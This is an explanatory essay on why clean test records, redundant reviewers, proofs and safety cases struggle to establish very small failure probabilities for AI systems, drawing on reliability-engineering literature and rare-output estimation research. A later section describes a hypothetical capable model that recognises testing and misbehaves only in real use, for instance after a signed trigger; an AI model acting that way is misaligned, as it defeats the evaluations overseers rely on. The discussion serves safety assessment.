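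A company that handles a million conversations a day would reach three million trials in three days, but a failure rate of one in a million would still give it about one failure a day. To support a claim that it should expect at most one failure a year, it would need about 1.1 billion conversations without a failure, which would take three years.

According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the 95% attached to this limit means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Suppose nine in ten models from a careless developer fail 1% of the time and the rest never fail. A model that passes 300 trials has a 95% upper limit of 1%, but there is a 31% chance that it is one of the faulty ones, because most of the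 developer's models are faulty.

### How much the starting belief matters

Bayesian methods include the starting belief in the calculation. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect if every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand. After n clean trials, the chance that the next one fails is

1 / (n + 2)

With n = 20, Laplace's rule gives a best estimate of 1 in 22, or 4.5%. For the same record, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15% (13.9% without the approximation).

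Few people think a well-tested system is as likely to fail 90% of the time as 1% of the time. A Beta distribution can represent other starting beliefs using two numbers, a and b, which work roughly like a imaginary failures and b imaginary successes. The estimated chance of failure is a/(a + b) before any trials and

a / (a + b + n)

after n clean ones. Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1.

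| a | b | Estimate before | Estimate after 20 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.83% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 999,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,020 |

The two people who start at 1% see the same evidence but end with estimates that differ by a factor of 17. The one with the smaller numbers believes that the system either almost always fails or almost never does, and 20 clean trials rule out the first possibility. The person in the last row starts with an estimate of one in a million, and the trials barely change it.

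### Counting releases instead of replies

For a catastrophe caused by a training error, a natural trial is a whole model release. None of the eleven 2026 Anthropic models counted earlier caused a catastrophe. Eleven clean trials give an upper limit of 24% per release, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1 in 13. These figures are large because there were so few trials, and they are not a reason to think the risk is anywhere near that high. Even if the industry released 100 models a year, collecting three million clean releases would take 30,000 years.

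The same arithmetic is more useful for ordinary errors. Reasoning leaked into the reward in all seven models Anthropic introduced between February and June, so Laplace's rule gives the next model an 8 in 9 chance of a leak. But those seven models shared training code, so they may count as only one observation, which would lower the chance to 2 in 3.

Releases also differ from one another. If each has its own chance of catastrophe, a clean record can bound only the average chance across past releases. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) distinguish the error from having a small sample from the doubt about whether a new product belongs with the old ones at all. More data reduces the sampling error but doesn't settle the doubt about similarity, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of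 software are.

This doubt is especially serious for AI because capability increases between releases. If the eleven models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, their record would be clean even if every one of them had a badly wrong objective. That record would then provide almost no evidence about the first model strong enough to cause one. The record has a further problem as evidence about human extinction, because anyone who checks it will find it clean.

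Littlewood and Strigini also apply Laplace's rule to development methods. If a method has produced n ultra-reliable products out of n, the estimated chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successes, the estimated chance that the next product is not ultra-reliable is still 1 in 22. They consider even this optimistic, since the products are rarely as alike as the formula assumes and few methods have a documented record of success.

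### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

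By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of testing on one machine. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met that target would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a test that ends at the first failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate.

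They also checked whether developers could test for a shorter time and extrapolate. Software tends to become more reliable as programmers remove bugs, and reliability growth models fit a curve to that improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one bug was removed to under 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs almost never cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

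Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so confidence in the repaired version must come largely from new testing. Retraining a language model can alter billions of weights, which is a far bigger change than a typical software fix, so trials of the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

Some systems can be tested much faster than they run in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system makes one decision a day, and testing that decision takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Developers can also run many copies of a language model at once, and a million copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But a developer would normally reach that scale only by releasing the model, so the testing would happen during public use.

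#### What a clean year promises

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean period implies about the next one. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, and that every value of λ seems equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failure has even odds of running another year without failure. Its chance of running another ten years without failure is 1 in 11.

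Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistically pessimistic, because it treats enormous failure rates as no less plausible than small ones. So they tried a more informed observer, who sees the system run for 1,000 hours without failing and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their worked example, the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test began, so the test raised it by four percentage points.

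Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still held the basic view but corrected a common misreading of it. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone can show, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can feasibly collect.

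### Starting from a partial belief

A Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend such a complete belief, but they might defend a less detailed one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many complete beliefs fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the test, so the assessor can't be accused of choosing a convenient one.

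Suppose the polite-reply company's assessor wants 95% confidence that the model is rude in at most one conversation in a million. From experience with similar models, she is 80% confident that the rate is at most one in ten million. The least favourable belief that fits puts that 80% at exactly one in ten million, the highest rate it allows. It puts the other 20% just above one in a million, where the model fails the requirement but is hardest to catch. After n clean conversations, her confidence is

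0.8 × (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ / [0.8 × (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ + 0.2 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% at about 1.7 million conversations. The table shows how the number changes with her starting confidence.

| Starting confidence in one in ten million | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 50% sure that the model meets the requirement needs more conversations to become 95% sure than the number the rule of three gives. This is reasonable, because a 95% probability that the model meets the requirement is a stronger claim than the rule's 95% confidence.

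Her starting belief also has to be about a lower rate than the one she wants to show. If she were 80% confident in one in a million itself, the least favourable belief would put the good models at one in a million and the bad ones just above it. No amount of clean operation could distinguish them, so her confidence would stay at 80%.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that a fairly high starting confidence could reduce the test mileage needed for self-driving cars to a feasible level. Starting confidence can't do the same for model releases. If the assessor had the same 80% belief about the chance of catastrophe per release, eleven clean releases would raise her confidence only to 80.0002%, so the claim would depend almost entirely on whatever justified the 80%.

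*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses the method to plan a gradual release of self-driving cars. It describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free operation raises a conservative estimate of the chance of getting through the next period without failure. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, for example, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, but a 91% chance of running for another 100. Small steps limit the damage from an early failure if the operator can survive it and learn from it, but a 9% risk per step would be far too high if the failure were a catastrophe.

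The same paper describes methods for applying evidence from one version of a system to the next, some of which assume that the change was an improvement. A developer can mistakenly believe this, as OpenAI did when it released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

All of these methods count a system's failures without looking at its internal workings. Researchers can look inside a language model, so they may be able to estimate the chance of an output that they would never see in a normal test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four ways of doing this.

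Wu and Hilton used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was a model choosing one particular token next. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then had each method estimate those probabilities from only 65,536 runs, so few that the token would almost never appear in ordinary sampling.

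Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose testers at the polite-reply company make half of their test conversations mention a bereavement, when the real share is 1 in 50,000. Each of those conversations should count for

(1/50,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/25,000

of a conversation. If 1,000 tests produce 500 rude replies, the estimated rate is 500 × 1/25,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 50,000, which is correct. The testers in this example already know what triggers the rudeness. Wu and Hilton's methods search for the trigger by calculating which changes to the text would push the model towards the target token.

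The other two methods don't look for a trigger. One records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. The other method, the simplest, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and estimates the token's probability from the tail of the curve.

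Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, followed by the recombined records. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. All the methods had substantial errors, and many estimates were exactly zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Someone testing a real model couldn't do this, because the true probability is what they are trying to find.

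Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models without that adjustment. They found that importance sampling often missed the rarest events entirely and so estimated their probability as zero. Recombining records avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

Their own method breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones. It starts with a set of the model's internal states and keeps those in which the target token comes closest to being the model's output. It then makes varied copies of those states, raises the threshold and repeats. If half the states pass each threshold, 30 rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. The estimates were centred closer to the true probability, but they varied more, and some were far too low.

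Parulekar and Liu's method usually did better than recombining records when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, recombining records could do better because it tends to overestimate. They suggest that people auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer that tendency. However, an auditor whose estimates are always far too high can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

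These are still laboratory exercises. The largest model had four layers, and the event was a single token, which a developer could block. A catastrophe would involve long sequences of text and actions. Parulekar and Liu mention two other 2026 projects that deal with longer outputs. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed question. They sample from a version of the model steered towards harm, then correct for the steering. Dorman and colleagues search directly among complete texts.

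#### Extrapolating from a small test

A developer might also test a model on a modest number of questions and project the results to the scale of real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this with elicitation probabilities, which are estimates of how often the model would give a harmful answer to each test question if asked it repeatedly. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they vary, and researchers use the pattern among the largest ones to make the projection.

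Suppose, for illustration, that one question in 10 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, one in 100 has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, one question in 100,000 will have at least a 1% chance. The developer can then expect harmful answers in a deployment with millions of questions, even though testers have seen none. The actual method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

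The forecast fails if the pattern doesn't continue. A fault triggered by one question in a million probably wouldn't show up in a test of 1,000, and a forecast projected from that test would miss it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that its forecasts assume that the test set captures the tail and that future questions resemble past ones. It defends the approach by comparing it with deliberate searches for bad behaviour, which can find failures too rare to matter in practice and still miss others by looking in the wrong place.

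### When a clean record means less than it seems

The polite-reply company could complete three million trials without a failure and still have a failure rate far above one in a million, because the calculation depends on assumptions about the trials that can't be checked just by counting them.

The test conversations have to resemble real ones. If a model is rude only to bereaved customers, and an epidemic makes bereavement ten times as common among them, rude replies become ten times as common too, even though the model hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

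The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the company's three million trials consist of 30,000 prompts, each run 100 times. If failure depends only on the prompt, the company effectively has 30,000 trials, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases like this, and reports that seeing some failures can allow confidence in a limit to grow towards certainty. A plausible explanation for this surprising result is that an isolated failure among many successes suggests that the tests aren't all repeating a single result.

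Testing can support a small failure probability only if somebody recognises failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for serious side effects when they read that a drug had none. If a checker notices only a fraction d of failures, the limit becomes 3/(dn). A checker that notices one in ten failures therefore needs 30 million trials with no observed failures to support a limit of one in a million.

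The chance that the checker is broken can also outweigh every other source of doubt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is broken and passes every reply, and that a model tested with a broken checker would fail once in 1,000 conversations. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 per conversation, ten times the target, and running more trials doesn't reduce it. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 2011 that because cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, the trustworthiness of the test equipment had become a more important source of doubt than the number of tests.

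Finally, the system must not behave differently because it is being tested. A capable language model, unlike a valve, might be able to distinguish a test from real use, and one that misbehaved only in real use would pass any number of trials. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least some small probability to any input it could receive after release. Researchers would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action across that distribution. They would have to define catastrophe narrowly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident.

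This would be hardest if the model waited for a sign of real use that testers couldn't fake, such as a digitally signed message. Importance sampling would probably return zero, because it has to find an input that sets off the behaviour. The methods that work from internal activity don't need to find one, which is Wu and Hilton's main reason for pursuing them even though these methods gave worse estimates in the contest.

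## Can redundancy, proof or argument support a smaller probability?

A developer who can't run millions of tests may hope to achieve a one-in-a-million miss rate by combining safeguards. If two safeguards each miss one error in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only once in a million. The developer could support each one-in-1,000 claim by planting about 3,000 errors and confirming that the safeguard catches them all, while testing the pair directly would require three million.

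Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. In one aircraft crash, a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system designed to survive the loss of one.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3p², or about three in a million when p is 1/1,000.

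Redundancy works well for hardware because worn parts tend to break at unrelated times. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a study led by NASA, it doesn't automatically work as well for software, where the faults are design mistakes. Two programmers working separately can still make the same mistake because they misunderstand the same thing.

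Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests.

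The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

| Programs failing on the same test | Tests expected if independent | Tests observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | about 126 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

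Some of the programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes for angles near zero. Angles of 0 and 0.001 radians have cosines of 1 and 0.9999995, so a program that keeps only a few digits treats them as equal. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of the two.

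Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, every program has an even chance of failing on it, and no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. Independence would predict that two programs fail together on one input in 4 million, but the true figure is

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4,000

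More generally, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The chance that two programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Voting still reduced the average failure rate about 17-fold, from 0.0007 of tests for a single program to 0.00004 for a group of three. If three programs had failed independently at the average rate, the reduction would have been nearly 500-fold.

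### The dispute over the experiment

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop the method, and three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually, that the tests were inadequate, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Their own experiment at UCLA, which used a stricter process, had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance.

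In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that a voter compares answers, so failures on the same inputs matter even when the underlying faults look different. The UCLA group hadn't published failure rates or tested for independence. Its 64-page specification had also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

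The best evidence came from a NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs and also rejected the assumption that they failed independently, but voting among the programs cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that the program versions did not fail independently on their problem, and they accepted that N-version programming might still be useful. Failures may be closer to independent elsewhere. Researchers who tested C compilers (programs that translate C code into machine code) with random inputs never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suspected this was because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways.

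Developers therefore have to measure dependence in each case, but they can't do this for very small probabilities, because showing that two programs almost never fail together takes the same impossibly long test that redundancy was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

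### AI models that check one another

Cost used to limit N-version programming, because five versions cost about five times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap enough that people are experimenting with the idea again. A developer can just as cheaply ask several models to review each change to its training code.

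We can't use students' programs from the 1980s to estimate how often AI reviewers miss the same mistake, but there are reasons to expect a lot of overlap. Different companies' models are trained on much of the same text, and two copies of one model have identical weights. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures. Giving one model three different prompts may likewise do little to keep it from missing the same mistakes each time.

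Even a modest overlap in the mistakes reviewers miss limits how much extra reviewers can help. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of mistakes. In the last column below, every reviewer misses the same half of these, and their misses are otherwise independent.

| Reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
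| 6 | 0.0001% | 5.00% |

Six independent reviewers would miss one mistake in a million. With the shared weakness, six reviewers miss one in 20, and so would sixty.

A developer could look for a shared weakness by planting 1,000 mistakes and comparing which ones each reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 100 and their errors are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same mistakes. An overlap of 50 would reveal a serious problem. An overlap of 10 would be reassuring about common mistakes, but the test would probably not detect a weakness that affects one mistake in 100,000.

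Reviewers who work from the same document also share its errors. If the polite-reply company's documentation lists the two replies in the wrong order, three models that check the code against it will all approve a script that reverses every label.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test checks one input at a time. People usually write these proofs with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step.

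The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the central program that controls what other programs can access), proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some versions, they also proved that the machine code matches the C code and that one application can't read or change another's data without permission. They finished the first proof in 2009 and report that, more than 15 years later, nobody has found a defect of the kind the proofs were meant to rule out in the roughly 10,000 verified lines. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

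Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a verified C compiler. CompCert's main theorem is that if the compiler turns a source program into machine code without reporting an error, the machine code behaves in a way that the source program allows. The theorem does not cover the earlier steps in which the compiler reads and checks the source text.

Researchers spent three years testing C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested had some. CompCert's bugs included six wrong-code errors, which make a compiler produce code that gives wrong answers, in its unverified front end. Another two bugs arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number. The researchers found no wrong-code errors in the middle part of CompCert, though they found many in that part of other compilers.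 By early 2011, tests using six years of processor time had found no wrong-code errors in the version of CompCert then under development.

According to a reply to Regehr in *Trust, But Verify*, later random tests did find another kind of problem, in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. These failures didn't contradict the theorem, which covers only programs that compile successfully, so even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

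### Bugs at the edges

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that a search of more than eight months found 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
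| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tools accept an incorrect program |
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in more than one piece |
| Verified protocols | 0 | — |

The bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines at the boundary between verified and unverified parts. This is encouraging because testers know where to look. Tests that Fonseca and colleagues wrote for the boundary could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and a proof does not protect a system that relies on a false assumption.

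seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for its proofs to apply. The list includes about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm processors, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and hardware that works correctly. If a cosmic ray changes the memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The proof assistant could also be wrong. People have found an average of about one critical bug a year in Coq, the one used for CompCert. seL4's developers use a different assistant, designed to keep the code they have to trust small, and consider a false assumption much more likely than a mistake in checking the proof.

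A proof can make errors in the verified code extremely unlikely without making the whole system equally safe. Even if a developer has verified 99% of a program, the remaining 1% could still contain a fault.

### Could a proof rule out a reversed reward?

For the bug that reversed the reward in the GPT-2 experiment, it probably could. The specification would require that, for every reply, the code returns

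r − βK

where r is the reward model's score and βK is the penalty for straying from ordinary language. After the bug, the code effectively returned

−r − βK

The specified value and the one the faulty code computes are equal only when r is zero, so nobody could have proved that the code met the specification. An attempt would have failed and exposed the error before training started. A proof would have to allow for small rounding errors, but the error from a reversed sign is far too large to pass as rounding. Developers could similarly prove that a script always loads the rater's chosen reply as the preferred one.

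Proving that code matches its specification does not reveal a sign error in the specification. The loss formula in OpenAI's paper is missing its minus sign, so a program proved to match it would train the reward model backwards.

One defence is to prove that the specification itself has the properties it should, such as that the loss falls when the preferred reply's score rises. The printed formula lacks this property, so trying to prove it would reveal the missing sign. Fonseca and colleagues recommend both proving such properties and testing specifications. seL4's developers still test verified code, partly to confirm that the specification describes what they intended.

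None of this can show that r measures politeness, because the company has no formula for politeness to compare it with. A proof that training uses the raters' choices correctly would apply equally to a model that flatters customers. It also wouldn't show how the trained model behaves in situations the ratings don't cover.

AI could greatly reduce the work of formal verification, since a proof assistant rejects invalid proofs and developers therefore don't have to trust the language model that writes them. A person still needs to read the theorem carefully, because a model might prove something easier than its users wanted. For example, it might prove that a script never returns reversed labels, which would be true even if the script never returned anything.

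Proving a design correct also doesn't ensure that it is built correctly. Raft, a method that lets several computers agree on shared data, has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs that implement it. Antithesis argues that such programs are only as sound as their programmers' assumptions, whether the programmers are people or language models. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the boundary bugs in the verified systems support it.

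### Adding up a safety case

Developers can combine tests, proofs and expert judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims that each need support.

Suppose the polite-reply company claims that its model is rude in at most one conversation in a million. The numbers below are an assessor's invented estimates of the chance that each supporting claim is false.

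| Supporting claim | Evidence | Chance it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The labels were loaded the right way round | Proof, plus a check of real files | 0.1% |
| The test conversations resemble real ones | Comparison with customer records | 2% |
| The checker recognises rude replies | Planted examples | 1% |
| The failure rate in the tests meets the limit | Clean trials, plus experience with similar models | 5% |
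| The released model is the one the company tested | Comparison of the files | 0.1% |

The chance that at least one of these claims is false is at most the sum of the five chances, 8.2%, whether or not the claims are independent. If the five claims together are enough to establish the main one, the assessor can be at least 91.8% confident in it. For 99.9999% confidence by this method, the five chances could add up to no more than one in a million, or one in 5 million each if they were equal. No comparison with customer records could establish with that much certainty that the test conversations are realistic.

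The one in a million in the company's claim is a failure rate, while the 91.8% measures how far the assessor trusts that rate. To get her overall estimate, she also has to consider what happens if the claim is false. If the rate would then be one in 10,000, her estimate is

0.918 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.082 × 1/10,000 ≈ 9/1,000,000

which is nine times the rate the company claims.

Several of the percentages in such a table will be judgements, since nobody has a large set of comparable cases. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal in risk management. The engineers who warned of danger before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to draw on either. Rough judgements are useful for finding the weakest part of a case, which here is the 5%. They can't support a confidence of 99.9999%, because nobody can use general experience to tell a one in 10,000 chance of being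 wrong from a one in a million chance.

A second line of evidence helps if it doesn't depend on the first, which may be hard for a frontier AI developer to arrange. A safety case might count training records, monitoring and evaluations as three independent lines of evidence, but one misunderstanding about how the company's systems work could weaken all three.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

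A safety case, a proof and a statistical calculation can all contain mistakes that their authors haven't noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied how much this matters when the estimated probability is very low. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report can give only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. The argument looks good, so a reader thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. She also thinks that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Her overall estimate should be

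0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

The reader's total is a thousand times higher than the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's estimate would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. If the reader's doubts about the argument stayed the same, replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower the total by only about 0.1%.

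A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious flaws is higher. They also report errors in about 1–2% of hospital drug doses, even though people try hard to get these simple calculations right. In another of their examples, which closely resembles a sign error, a data-processing mistake produced mirror images of the real protein structures and led to the retraction of five prominent papers.

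Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in an argument's calculations from mistakes in its model and in the underlying theory. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Their theory was fine, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. An estimate of the risk from a sign error could fail in the same way if it left out, for example, a setting that changes after testing.

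Long arguments have more places to go wrong. An influential analysis of an earlier collider put the risk that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

### What if the argument is flawed but the danger isn't real?

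A flawed argument for safety doesn't make a catastrophe likely. An arithmetical mistake in calculating the risk that a bridge will collapse doesn't weaken the bridge. The size of the correction depends heavily on P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. The table still uses the report's one-in-a-billion estimate and the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw.

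| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Experts missed a serious flaw in the collider's safety assessment, but correcting it didn't reveal a serious danger. The assessment relied partly on the fact that the Earth and Moon had survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, since nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. By then the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and got an even lower limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

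Someone who uses this reply still has to explain why P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, is small. Ord and colleagues give an example for the Large Hadron Collider, with an acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed the roughly 6.5 billion people alive at the time, so the overall probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They considered it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument.

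The best support for a low probability is a second argument that still holds if the first is wrong. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. It then argued that any that didn't evaporate would keep their electric charge, in which case natural collisions had already shown them to be harmless. Finally, it argued that if both arguments were wrong, black holes that grew dangerously fast would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

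If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if a flaw in the first gives a 10% chance of a flaw in the second, that chance is one in 10,000. Experts who studied the same textbooks may write separate arguments and still overlook the same thing, as the students did with their radar programs.

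Ord and colleagues also applied their method to their own paper. Suppose a report estimates a probability of one in a billion. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and readers should accept that figure, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the overall estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

### Events that deserve tiny probabilities

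Some tiny probabilities remain tiny even after allowing for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-10-million chance of winning if the draw is fair, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone has rigged the draw. As far as the ticket's owner knows, a rigged draw is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other, so the chance of winning is still about one in 10 million.

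The same reasoning may apply to a catastrophe as specific as the worst possible future. A participant in the 2020 discussion pointed out that a system could bring it about only if nearly everything except the sign were right.

Specific events aren't always improbable, though. One bug made GPT-2 give explicit replies to innocent openings every time, even though such replies are a minute fraction of the texts it could have written and would have seemed very improbable to someone who simply counted the possibilities. Unlike a lottery machine, which has no tendency to pick a particular ticket, a sign error tends to produce the opposite of what the developers want. The argument from specificity is also much weaker for extinction, because many different errors could cause it.

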